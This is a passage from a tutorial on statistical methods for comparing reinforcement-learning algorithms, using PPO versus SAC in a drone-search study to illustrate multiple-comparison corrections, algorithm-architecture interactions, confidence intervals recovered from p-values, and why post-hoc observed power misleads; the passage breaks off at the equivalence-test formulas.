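Agarwal and colleagues tested these tools on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent has only 100,000 steps to learn each game. Published results mostly used three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five recent algorithms 100 times on every game, then simulated smaller experiments by sampling from those runs. The median score varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. It was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by about 0.05 between three runs and 100, while the interquartile mean differed by only 0.006. SPR's lead in median score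 over another algorithm, DER, was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more.

They also found that some studies scored their own runs differently from the results they compared them with. The published results for the algorithm CURL used the highest of ten evaluations during training, while its rivals' results used performance at the end. When they scored DER by its maximum too, it did far better than CURL. The drone study avoids this mismatch because it used a maximum for every agent.

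### Why 26 games make a few runs go further

Agarwal and Castro (2021) point out in *RLiable* that three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. If runs vary equally on every game, the mean of all 78 scores has about a quarter of the standard error of a mean from five runs on a single task.

Combining 26 games also makes the intervals more reliable. Five scores may give a spread that is much too small on one game and too large on another, but these errors largely average out across the games. The table below gives the approximate share of 95% percentile intervals that would contain the true mean, assuming normally distributed scores. The figures were calculated for this comparison and are not from the paper.

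| Runs per task | One task | Mean over 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 93% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues found much the same with real scores. For averages over all 26 games, 5 to 10 runs per game were enough to bring the intervals' coverage close to 95%. A single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games coverage still fell short of 95% with 30. Their paper therefore supports using a handful of runs to compare averages over a large benchmark, but not using only five runs in a single environment. The drone study has only one search task, and its different architectures don't substitute for different games unless the aim is to average over the architectures.

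### Correcting for several comparisons

A researcher who compares PPO and SAC separately with four architectures has four chances of a false positive. If the algorithms are equally good in every case and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so each test here requires p ≤ 0.0125. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

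| Architecture | p-value | Threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.008 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Convolutional | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| LSTM | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| Autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.05 | No |

In this invented case, three differences are significant without correction, two with Holm's method, and only the first with Bonferroni's. Under Holm's method, the last difference would not be significant even if its p-value were 0.04 instead of 0.40, because the method stops at the LSTM.

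Small experiments can make it impossible to reach significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. With four runs per algorithm, an exact rank test can't give a p-value below 0.029, so it can't meet the 0.025 threshold required for even two comparisons. Five runs per algorithm allow up to six comparisons. *Seeing Before Colliding* lists eight one-sided tests, and the smallest p-value is 0.018. Holm's method across all eight would require the smallest to be at most 0.00625, so none of them would pass.

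The result also depends on which tests share one correction, a group called a family. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* corrects across the five methods it compares with SAC in each environment. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) corrects across ten environments for each rival method. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the results. Holm's method has little power when the family is very large. For such families, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This allows a few false positives but detects more differences.

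Tests that a paper leaves out can matter as much as those it corrects. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, added an energy-based reward to four algorithms in four environments, with five runs each. They applied Welch's test to only two of the 16 comparisons, SAC on a four-legged robot and SAC on a hopping one, and both were significant. They explain that they had also tested each component of their method in these two environments. Calculations from their published means and standard deviations give p < 0.05 for these two comparisons and none of the other 14. If all 16 formed one family, the four-legged robot's result would easily remain significant under Holm's method. The hopping robot's would not, because its p-value of 0.0087 is above the threshold for the second-smallest p-value, which is 0.05/15, or 0.0033.

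### Test, sidedness and unit

A p-value is hard to interpret unless the paper names the test, its sidedness and the unit of observation. For the ten scores at the start of this section, Welch's two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.060. A one-sided test for a lead by SAC gives 0.030, which is significant. Reporting the one-sided result would be misleading unless the researcher had decided before training, rather than after seeing the means, that only a lead by SAC mattered.

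Mistaking the unit of analysis can do more damage. *The Latent Bridge* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, uses 12 episodes per cell, four from each of three seeds. The seeds set the game's starting state, and the agent always chooses the action it rates highest, so episodes with the same seed often follow the same path. The 12 scores may then contain only three different results, and none of the variation comes from retraining the agent. Because the paper describes its unit, readers can discount the p-values accordingly.

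*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* provides nearly everything a reader needs to interpret its significance tests. Each observation is the mean reward of one run, and each method has ten independent runs per environment. The paper uses two-sided Welch tests because the spreads differed and the runs were not paired. It reports every p-value before and after Holm's correction and identifies the tests in each family.

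The drone study gives few of these details for its "p-test". If the reported values of 0.61 and 0.48 are two-sided, the one-sided values in the direction of the observed leads would be about 0.31 and 0.24 under any of the usual symmetric tests, so switching to one-sided tests would not have made either result significant. The missing group sizes matter more, because without them a reader can't calculate how large a difference the tests could have detected.

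## Separating the algorithm's effect from the architecture's

If the PPO and SAC runs used different networks, or the same networks in different proportions, a significance test between the two groups compares the networks as well as the algorithms. Separating the two effects requires a crossed design, in which each algorithm is run with every architecture, and an analysis that treats each combination as its own group. In the drone study, such an analysis shows that PPO and SAC performed almost equally on average across four architectures, although they differed clearly with three of them.

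### The parts of a score

In a crossed design, the score of a single run is the sum of five parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+(\alpha\beta)_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the score of run $k$ with algorithm $i$ and architecture $j$, and $\mu$ is the average of all the cell means, where a cell is one pairing of an algorithm with an architecture. The algorithm effect $\alpha_i$ is the algorithm's average over all architectures minus $\mu$, and the architecture effect $\beta_j$ is the architecture's average over all algorithms minus $\mu$. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{ij}$, which is a single symbol and not a product, is what remains of the cell's mean after subtracting $\mu$, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$. The run noise $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the run's score minus its cell's mean.

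The drone study's eight shared-architecture cells have an average score of 0.097. PPO's average is 0.0005 below that, and the convolutional network's is 0.028 below. Without an interaction, PPO with the convolutional network would score about 0.069. Its actual score was 0.102, so the interaction is 0.033.

If every interaction term is zero, SAC's lead over PPO is the same with every architecture, and the algorithm effects describe it completely. Otherwise, the algorithm effects describe only the average lead across architectures, which may not match the lead with any particular one.

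### PPO with one network against SAC with another

If a researcher trains PPO only with a convolutional network and SAC only with an LSTM, the difference between the two mean scores is the sum of the differences in algorithm effect, architecture effect, and the interaction between them. More runs make the estimate of this sum more precise, but they cannot show how much each part contributed.

The drone study has the two missing cells, so its data show how much the answer can vary. PPO with the convolutional network scored 0.102 and SAC with the LSTM scored 0.084, a drop of 0.018. There are two ways to divide that drop between the algorithm and the network:

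| Order of the changes | Effect of switching to SAC | Effect of switching to the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Network first, then algorithm | +0.041 | −0.058 |
| Algorithm first, then network | −0.066 | +0.048 |

Switching to SAC helps with the LSTM and hurts with the convolutional network. A study with only the two original cells would show neither.

The space robot study compared two such cells, since SAC's network had one more hidden layer than PPO's. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu explain that the network sizes follow common defaults for each algorithm, a sensible choice for comparing complete agents. The extra layer is unlikely to account for the 71-percentage-point gap in success rate, but measuring its contribution would require running each algorithm with the other's network.

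Picking each algorithm's best architecture after seeing the scores adds selection bias, just as tuning does. The bias cancels out of the comparison only in special cases, such as when the algorithms are equally good with every architecture and have the same spread of scores, number of runs and number of architectures. Suppose PPO and SAC are each run on Pendulum five times with each of four architectures, and all eight combinations have the same true mean score. If single runs have a standard deviation of 20 points for PPO and 40 for SAC, the best architecture's observed mean will overstate the true mean by an average of about 9 points for PPO and 18 for SAC, so SAC will appear about 9 points better on average.

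In the drone study, PPO with frame stacking clearly did best with the convolutional network, which was 0.036 ahead of the next. The best network for SAC was much less certain. The LSTM beat the fully connected network by 0.005, less than half the standard error of that difference, so the fully connected network could easily have come out ahead in another set of runs.

### The drone study cell by cell

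Ewers and colleagues do not give the number of runs in each cell, but readers can infer it from their averages. As noted earlier, their scores for the frame-stacking LSTM imply that about 65% of its runs used PPO, and the average episode length and average reward per step give the same share. Similar calculations for the other architectures and for each algorithm's overall averages give 40 PPO runs and 31 SAC runs, excluding recurrent PPO.

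These counts are inferred, but together with the cell means they reproduce all ten averages the paper gives for PPO and SAC (score, reward per step, episode length, training time and training steps for each algorithm). They also reproduce the standard deviations of the scores, 0.054 for PPO and 0.066 for SAC. Some of the powers of ten and column positions behind the cell values below are also inferred, and the same agreement supports them.

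| Architecture | PPO: mean (SD), runs | SAC: mean (SD), runs | SAC minus PPO | p, inferred runs | p, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.102 (0.019), 9 | 0.036 (0.030), 6 | −0.066 | 0.0015 | 0.004 |
| Fully connected | 0.066 (0.012), 9 | 0.079 (0.025), 8 | +0.013 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| LSTM | 0.044 (0.009), 11 | 0.084 (0.017), 6 | +0.041 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Autoencoder | 0.176 (0.007), 11 | 0.192 (0.012), 11 | +0.016 | 0.001 | 0.035 |

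The p-values come from two-sided Welch's tests that are not in the paper. The last column uses the stated minimum of five runs per agent, as a check on the inferred run counts. PPO leads with the convolutional network, and SAC leads with the LSTM and the autoencoder. All three differences remain significant after Holm's correction for four tests when the inferred counts are used, but the autoencoder difference is no longer significant with five runs per agent.

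The p-value for the convolutional architecture is only approximate, because SAC's scores with it are probably skewed. They cannot fall below zero, and their standard deviation is almost as large as their mean. The autoencoder agents also had very different hyperparameters from the others, so "architecture" in this analysis includes those settings.

### Pooled and equal-weight means

The pooled mean averages all of an algorithm's runs, so architectures with more runs count for more. The equal-weight mean averages the algorithm's mean scores on each architecture, so every architecture counts equally. The two means can rank the algorithms differently when an algorithm has more runs on some architectures than on others.

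In this invented Pendulum example, PPO does better with both networks:

| Network | PPO: mean, runs | SAC: mean, runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −150, 4 | −160, 16 |
| LSTM | −250, 16 | −270, 4 |
| Pooled mean | −230 | −182 |
| Equal-weight mean | −200 | −215 |

SAC's pooled mean is 48 points higher only because most of its runs used the better network. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that has the same direction in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

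The drone study has a milder version of this problem. When each architecture counts equally, the mean is 0.097 for PPO and 0.098 for SAC. Pooling all runs gives means of 0.098 and 0.112, a lead of 0.014 for SAC. More than 90% of that lead comes from the unequal run counts. The autoencoder, by far the best architecture, accounts for 35% of SAC's runs but only 28% of PPO's, and SAC also has fewer runs with its failing convolutional network. This is not a full Simpson's paradox, because which algorithm does better depends on the architecture.

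The inferred counts also help explain the two tests that Ewers and colleagues report, whose means match no values in their tables. Pooling each algorithm's convolutional and autoencoder runs gives means of 0.143 for PPO and 0.137 for SAC, exactly those reported for the first test. Replacing SAC's convolutional runs with its LSTM runs gives a mean of 0.154, also exactly as reported for the second test. PPO's mean would then be 0.143 in both tests because both used the same 20 PPO runs.

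If this reconstruction is right, the first test covered only two of the four architectures, although the paper describes it as covering all of them. In the second test, more than half of the runs in each group used the autoencoder, so it did not isolate the frame-stacking agents. A t-test on the reconstructed groups gives a p-value of about 0.48 for the second comparison, which matches the paper. For the first it gives about 0.78, so the reported 0.61 remains unexplained. The combined autoencoder mean of 0.201 must still come from a different set of runs.

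SAC's lead in the second test also depends on the run counts. PPO's frame-stacking agent beat SAC's by 0.018, and SAC's autoencoder agent beat PPO's by 0.016. If the two architectures were weighted equally, PPO would lead by 0.001. SAC leads by 0.011 in the pooled means because a larger share of its runs used the autoencoder.

Equal weighting needs a justification, because it gives the crash-prone convolutional network as much influence as the autoencoder, which a rescue team would be far more likely to use. It also gives frame stacking three quarters of the weight, since three of the four architectures use it. A researcher who knows how often people will use each architecture can set the weights to match. Run counts are rarely a good substitute, because they tend to depend on which agents needed little compute to train or finished early.

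### These four architectures or architectures in general

A tie between equal-weight means can support very different conclusions, depending on what the researcher wants to generalize to. One question is whether SAC would still be level with PPO if someone trained the same eight agents again from new seeds. In that case only run noise matters. The standard error of the average difference comes from the standard errors of the four separate differences:

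$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2+\text{SE}_3^2+\text{SE}_4^2}$$

For the drone study this is about 0.005.

Only four observations are available to judge whether SAC would also be level with PPO on untried architectures, one difference per architecture: −0.066, 0.013, 0.041 and 0.016. Their standard deviation is 0.046, so the standard error of their mean is $0.046/\sqrt{4} = 0.023$. This calculation treats the four architectures as a random sample of those that researchers might use, which is doubtful because Ewers and colleagues chose them deliberately.

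| Cells included | Generalizing to | SAC's average lead | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs | New runs of the same agents | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.011 | 0.83 |
| All four pairs | New architectures | 0.001 | −0.072 to 0.074 | 0.97 |
| Without the convolutional pair | New runs of the same agents | 0.023 | 0.014 to 0.032 | below 0.001 |
| Without the convolutional pair | New architectures | 0.023 | −0.014 to 0.061 | 0.12 |

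The data rule out an average lead of much more than 0.01 for either algorithm on these four architectures, but they rule out very little about architectures in general. More runs of the same agents would hardly help with the general question, because run noise accounts for only about 4% of the variance among the four differences. If differences on other architectures vary as much as these do, detecting an average lead of 0.02 with 80% power would take more than 40 architectures.

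Without the convolutional pair, SAC leads with all three remaining architectures, and the average lead for new runs becomes highly significant. Leaving the pair out may be reasonable for someone who could fix the crashes, while someone who has to use the software as it is may reasonably keep it. But a researcher who decides after seeing the scores can choose whichever option supports the conclusion they prefer.

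### Significant with one network and not with another

SAC's lead is almost the same size with both networks: 0.016 with the autoencoder and 0.013 with the fully connected network. The leads differ by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.011 (p = 0.79), so the results don't show that SAC's advantage depends on which of these two networks it uses. In the table of cells, the lead is significant with the autoencoder (p = 0.001) but not with the fully connected network (p = 0.21), mainly because the autoencoder's scores vary less from run to run.

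*The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes this mistake. In its invented example, one study estimates an effect of 25 (p = 0.012) and another an effect of 10 (p = 0.32), each with a standard error of 10. The difference between the effects is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so the two studies don't clearly disagree.

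A wide gap between two p-values can be weak evidence that the effects differ. Gelman (2019) points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* that results with p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and a test of the difference gives p = 0.28. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, people very often infer an interaction from one significant and one non-significant result.

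To test for an interaction, the researcher has to compare the differences directly. SAC's lead is −0.066 with the convolutional network and 0.041 with the LSTM, a difference of 0.106 with a standard error of 0.015 and a p-value far below 0.001. This pair of architectures is the most extreme of six, but the p-value is still below 0.001 after multiplying it by six to correct for that. The drone data therefore contain strong evidence of an interaction, even though some pairs of architectures show none.

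Most interactions are harder to detect than this one. Consider a balanced two-by-two design, with two algorithms, two architectures, $n$ runs per cell and a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are SAC's leads with the two architectures, each has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. The average effect and the interaction then have the standard errors

$$\text{SE}\!\left(\frac{D_1+D_2}{2}\right)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \text{SE}(D_1-D_2)=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

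The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. An experiment with 80% power for the average effect has about 29% power for an equally large interaction.

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, argues that interactions are often smaller than average effects. The required number of runs depends on how the lead changes between the architectures:

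| SAC's lead with each architecture | Average effect | Interaction | Runs needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times as many |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times as many |
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | The same number |

In the first case, an experiment with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for the interaction. Significant results overstate the interaction more than threefold on average. Gelman advises accepting the uncertainty about an interaction instead of searching for a significant one.

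These multiples compare the interaction with the average over both architectures. If a researcher has already found a lead with one architecture and wants to know whether it shrinks with another, the standard error of the interaction is only $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the original lead. Detecting that the lead disappears takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting the lead itself. By Data Colada's calculation, detecting a 70% reduction takes four times as many runs per cell, and there are twice as many cells.

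Gelman also notes that when an effect is 40 in one group and 0 in the other, the average may not be of much interest. That applies even more to the drone study, where the leading algorithm changes with the architecture. For someone choosing an agent, the separate results for each architecture are more useful than the average of 0.001.

### Crossed experiments in 2025 and 2026

Many studies vary only the architecture or only the algorithm. *RLBenchNet* (Smirnov and Gu, 2025) compared seven networks with roughly equal numbers of weights, all trained with PPO. On simulated robots, the fully connected network did best at two-legged walking, while recurrent and attention-based networks did best at hopping. These results can guide someone who uses PPO, but because the study tested no other algorithm, they cannot show whether the same networks would be best with SAC.

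Lee and colleagues tested one architecture, SimBa, in several algorithms. SimBa normalizes the observations, gives information a direct path around each block of layers, and normalizes again before the output. On difficult humanoid and dog tasks, they found that it raised the average return by 570 points in SAC, 480 in DDPG and 170 in TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment. The gains in SAC and DDPG differ by less than a fifth, which suggests that the benefit is not specific to one update rule.

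The smaller gain in TD-MPC2 is harder to interpret as an interaction. In SAC and DDPG, Lee and colleagues replaced the whole policy and critic networks, but in TD-MPC2 they replaced only the part that encodes observations and kept the number of weights the same. They used three runs for TD-MPC2 and ten for the others. They tested PPO only in Craftax, an open-ended survival game, so the study does not show whether SimBa helps SAC more than PPO on the same task.

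SimBa's effect also depends on network size. When Lee and colleagues enlarged SAC's networks from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, performance fell with a standard fully connected network and rose with SimBa. Comparing the two architectures at a single size would not have shown this.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) came closest to the design needed for comparing PPO and SAC. Pigozzi and Levin trained each algorithm with both a fully connected network and a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, and did ten runs of each combination in each of six environments. DQN replaced SAC in the two environments with discrete actions. All runs used the default Stable-Baselines3 settings. The experiment produced 50,400 test episodes but only 240 independent runs.

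The study tested whether learning is related to a measure of how well a network's internal activity predicts its own future. It varied the algorithm and the network to check that the result was robust, not to rank the algorithms. A crossed design suits that purpose because a pattern that appears in all four cells is unlikely to come from one combination. But the default settings may suit PPO better than SAC, or one network better than the other, so differences in return between the cells would be a weak basis for a ranking.

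An algorithm can also interact with choices other than the network. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) crosses PPO, DQN and SAC with different ways of splitting a complicated action into parts, using 1,100 runs with five seeds per experiment. SAC did best when all actions were continuous, and its discrete version did poorly. For PPO with continuous actions, most ways of splitting the action made little difference. These results are averaged over environments. They show which choices tend to suit each algorithm, but the ranking could be reversed on individual tasks.

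Two studies from August 2026 report strong interactions between algorithm and architecture, but the amount of evidence differs greatly between them. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) crossed three ways of updating networks with two network sizes, small and large. They trained three runs of each of the six combinations, then placed the agents in a simulated ecology to compete for space. One combination beat another if it won at least two of three matched pairs of runs. Pure evolution beat all five opponents with the small network and none with the large one.

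The contrast is striking, but it depends on only three trained agents for each combination. Even if two combinations were equally good, one would always win at least two out of three comparisons, and an unusually strong agent can beat several opponents at once. Ge and Cheng account for this by treating only the three training runs per combination as independent, although they ran 198 evaluations, and by not declaring a universal winner.

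Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained PPO with six networks, with and without a bonus for seeing something new, using ten runs per cell. In one task, the agent had to discover an invisible path by trial and error. In another, it had to look at an object and choose the matching one at the end of a corridor. The table gives success rates for the five networks with memory, using a bonus called E3B.

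| Network | Path, no bonus | Path, bonus | Object, no bonus | Object, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

On the path task, the bonus greatly helped two networks and barely helped the GRU and LSTM. On the object task, the GRU and LSTM were among the networks that gained most. In a third task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence in reverse, the bonus made almost no difference. A study with only one network or only one task could therefore have found a large benefit or almost none, depending on which it used.

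Malegaonkar and colleagues tested the interaction with an F statistic, which compares how much the bonus's effect varies between networks with how much scores vary between runs. Because the scores were far from normally distributed, they obtained p-values by shuffling the bonus labels among the runs of each network and recalculating the statistic up to 20,000 times. With E3B, the p-value was 0.0002 for the path task and 0.00005 for the object task. For the sequence task, it was 0.61 or 0.58, depending on when the agent received its reward.

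This shuffling assumes that a run would have scored the same with or without the bonus, so the null hypothesis is that the bonus has no effect on any network. A bonus that helped every network equally would also violate that assumption, so the shuffling does not strictly test for an interaction. Subtracting the average effect of the bonus before shuffling would come closer. On the path task, there is little doubt about the interaction anyway, because the gain from the bonus was 0.46 for GatedDeltaNet (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.03 for the LSTM (interval 0.02 to 0.05).

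The interaction is less clear on the object task because it depends partly on the scale. The bonus brought the five networks' success rates closer together, but Malegaonkar and colleagues report that this effect roughly disappears on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 1. It also disappears when they include the sixth network, which has no memory and stayed near chance with the bonus. On the path task, the bonus widened the differences between networks on both scales.

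Changing the scale can make one lead look larger or smaller than another, but it is much less likely to reverse the order of two groups whose runs barely overlap. In the drone study, PPO was ahead on the convolutional network and SAC was ahead on the LSTM. This reversal is therefore stronger evidence of an interaction than if one algorithm had led on both networks by different amounts.

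## What a non-significant p-value does and does not show

The drone study's first test gave p = 0.61 for a PPO lead of 0.006. If PPO and SAC had the same true mean and the test's other assumptions held, 61% of repeated experiments would show a difference at least that large in either direction.

| Reading of p = 0.61 | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| There is a 61% chance that the algorithms do not differ | No |
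| The algorithms do not differ | No |
| The algorithms are equivalent for practical purposes | No |
| The study was too small | Not from the p-value alone |
| The data fit many differences, including none | Yes, if the test's assumptions hold |

### Why most of these readings fail

The p-value is calculated by assuming that the algorithms do not differ, so it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists treating it as that probability first among 25 misinterpretations. It is also wrong to say there is a 61% chance that luck alone produced the 0.006 gap. The probability that two algorithms are equal depends partly on how plausible that was before the experiment, which a p-value does not take into account.

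A large p-value does not prove that there is no difference, because small or noisy experiments often miss real differences. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, when a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting a clinically worthwhile difference, no better than its chance of a false positive if the treatments did not differ. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

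This kind of mistake can delay the use of something that works. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five of which gave a significant result. Together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognize the benefit because most of the individual trials were not significant.

Showing practical equivalence requires evidence against differences large enough to matter, and p = 0.61 provides none by itself. A true PPO lead of 0.012 is as far from the observed lead of 0.006 as zero is, so a test of that lead would also give p = 0.61. The difference that fits the data best is 0.006 itself, which would give p = 1. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Statistical Significance and P-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) makes the general point that many other hypotheses may fit the data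 as well as the null hypothesis or better.

A high p-value can come from the lack of a true difference or from too few measurements for the amount of noise, as Colas and colleagues explain in their guide for reinforcement learning. If two algorithms had equal means, 39% of experiments of any size would give a p-value above 0.61, so a large p-value alone does not show that there were too few runs. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to know how precise the estimate is and how large a difference would matter.

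A non-significant p-value means that the data are compatible with many differences, including none, but only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests all of these assumptions together, so a broken one can make it large as well as small. In the drone study, the differences also ran in opposite directions on different networks, and pooling the results partly cancelled them.

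### Recovering an interval from a difference and a p-value

A confidence interval shows which differences fit the data, but Ewers and colleagues do not report one. A reader can recover an approximate interval using a method that Altman and Bland (2011) describe in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*. The first step is to convert the two-sided p-value into $z$, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. Dividing the difference $D$ by $z$ then gives the standard error:

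$$\text{SE}=\frac{|D|}{z},\qquad \text{95\% interval}=D\pm 1.96\times\text{SE}$$

In one example, 49% of patients taking zinc recovered within two days, compared with 32% of a control group (p = 0.032). That p-value corresponds to a $z$ of 2.14, so the standard error of the 17-point difference is 7.9 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 32.6 points.

The next table applies the method to the drone study's two tests. These calculations are not in the paper.

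| | All architectures | Selected architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Observed lead | PPO by 0.006 | SAC by 0.011 |
| p-value | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| $z$ | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Standard error | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 95% interval | −0.017 to 0.029 (PPO minus SAC) | −0.020 to 0.042 (SAC minus PPO) |
| Largest PPO lead not excluded | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Largest SAC lead not excluded | 0.017 | 0.042 |

Both intervals are wide relative to scores of about 0.14. The first includes a PPO lead equal to a fifth of SAC's mean and a SAC lead of 0.016, which is as large as SAC's lead with the autoencoder.

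The ends of an interval are not sharp boundaries. With a standard error of 0.012, different assumptions about PPO's true lead give these p-values:

| Assumed true lead of PPO | p-value |
|---|---|
| −0.020 | 0.03 |
| −0.010 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 1.00 |
| 0.012 | 0.61 |
| 0.020 | 0.23 |
| 0.030 | 0.04 |

The 95% interval contains every possible lead with a p-value above 0.05. The data fit a lead of 0.028, which is inside the interval, almost as badly as a lead of 0.030, which is outside it.

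The published means are rounded to three decimal places, which limits the precision of the recovered intervals. The first difference could be anything from 0.005 to 0.007, and its standard error anything from about 0.010 to 0.014. The method also assumes a test that compares a difference in means with its standard error, so it does not apply if the unexplained "p-test" was a rank test. Altman and Bland warn that the method is not correct for t-tests on small samples, although with 20 runs per algorithm the correction would move each end of the interval by only about 0.001.

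The groups of runs that seem to reproduce the published means provide a partial check on the recovered standard errors. For the second test, they give a standard error of 0.016, the same as the recovered value. For the first, they give 0.020 instead of the recovered 0.012, and an interval from about −0.035 to 0.047. If those groups are right, the interval recovered from p = 0.61 is little more than half as wide as it should be. The comparison is flawed with either interval, because both describe a difference between two mixtures of architectures.

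### Power calculated from the observed difference

After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate the test's power by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. This quantity, called observed power, contains no new information, because it depends only on the p-value and the significance level. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with a known standard error,

$$\text{observed power}=\Phi(z-1.96)+\Phi(-z-1.96)$$

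where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $z$ comes from the p-value as before.

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.27 | 20% |
| 0.48 | 11% |
| 0.61 | 8% |
| 1.00 | 5% |

A non-significant result therefore almost always comes with low observed power. The 18% power in the first Pendulum example was observed power. It assumed a true lead equal to the observed lead of 20 points, so it followed from p = 0.27 and the number of runs.

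Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, criticized power calculations done after an experiment and found articles recommending them in 19 applied journals. The practice has continued, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) lists observed power as a common reporting error.

Observed power can also fail to distinguish an inconclusive result from one that rules out any effect of practical interest. Schmidt and Heimel (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, compare two medical results that both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. Someone who looked only at the power would call both studies too small. Each result is a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means no difference. One estimate is 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.91, which leaves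 room for a large benefit or a large harm. The other is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which excludes any effect large enough to matter in practice.

Power is more useful when it is calculated for a difference chosen in advance. If the standard error in the drone study's first test was 0.012, the test had 14% power to detect a true lead of 0.01 and 40% power to detect a lead of 0.02, so a non-significant result was likely even if one algorithm truly led by 0.02. Power reached 80% only for a lead of 0.033, almost a quarter of the average score. A researcher can use these figures to plan the next experiment or to judge whether this one was worth running.

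Even this kind of power is a poor measure of what the data show after they are collected. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with an observed mean of 2 and a standard error of 1.0255. The result just misses significance, and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. A reader who relied on the test's 97% power to detect a true mean of 4 might wrongly conclude that the result rules out 4, which is inside the interval.

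The same reasoning can rank two experiments in the wrong order. In this invented example, SAC leads by 0.02 in both experiments, and neither result is significant.

| Standard error | p-value | 95% interval | Power for a lead of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.07 | −0.002 to 0.042 | 78% |
| 0.020 | 0.32 | −0.019 to 0.059 | 32% |

In terms of power, the more precise experiment gives stronger support for no difference, because it would probably have detected a difference if there were one. Yet its p-value is lower and its interval barely includes zero. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

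Observed power is not a sound way to interpret the same study's p-value, but not everyone accepts a blanket rule against calculating power after a study. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects that researchers treat power calculated beforehand as always desirable and power calculated afterwards as suspect. The objection has some merit, since a power calculation done beforehand can be just as misleading if it uses a guessed effect size.

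### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the algorithms differ by at least some margin $\Delta$, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend the most common version, two one-sided tests. For PPO and SAC, it has four steps:

1. Before training, choose a margin, such as 0.01 in probability efficiency.
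2. Estimate the difference $D$ between the means and its standard error.
3. Test whether the true difference is above $-\Delta$, and separately whether it is below $\Delta$, each at the 0.05 level.
4. Declare equivalence within the margin only if both tests are significant. The larger of their two p-values is the p-value for equivalence.

The two test statistics are

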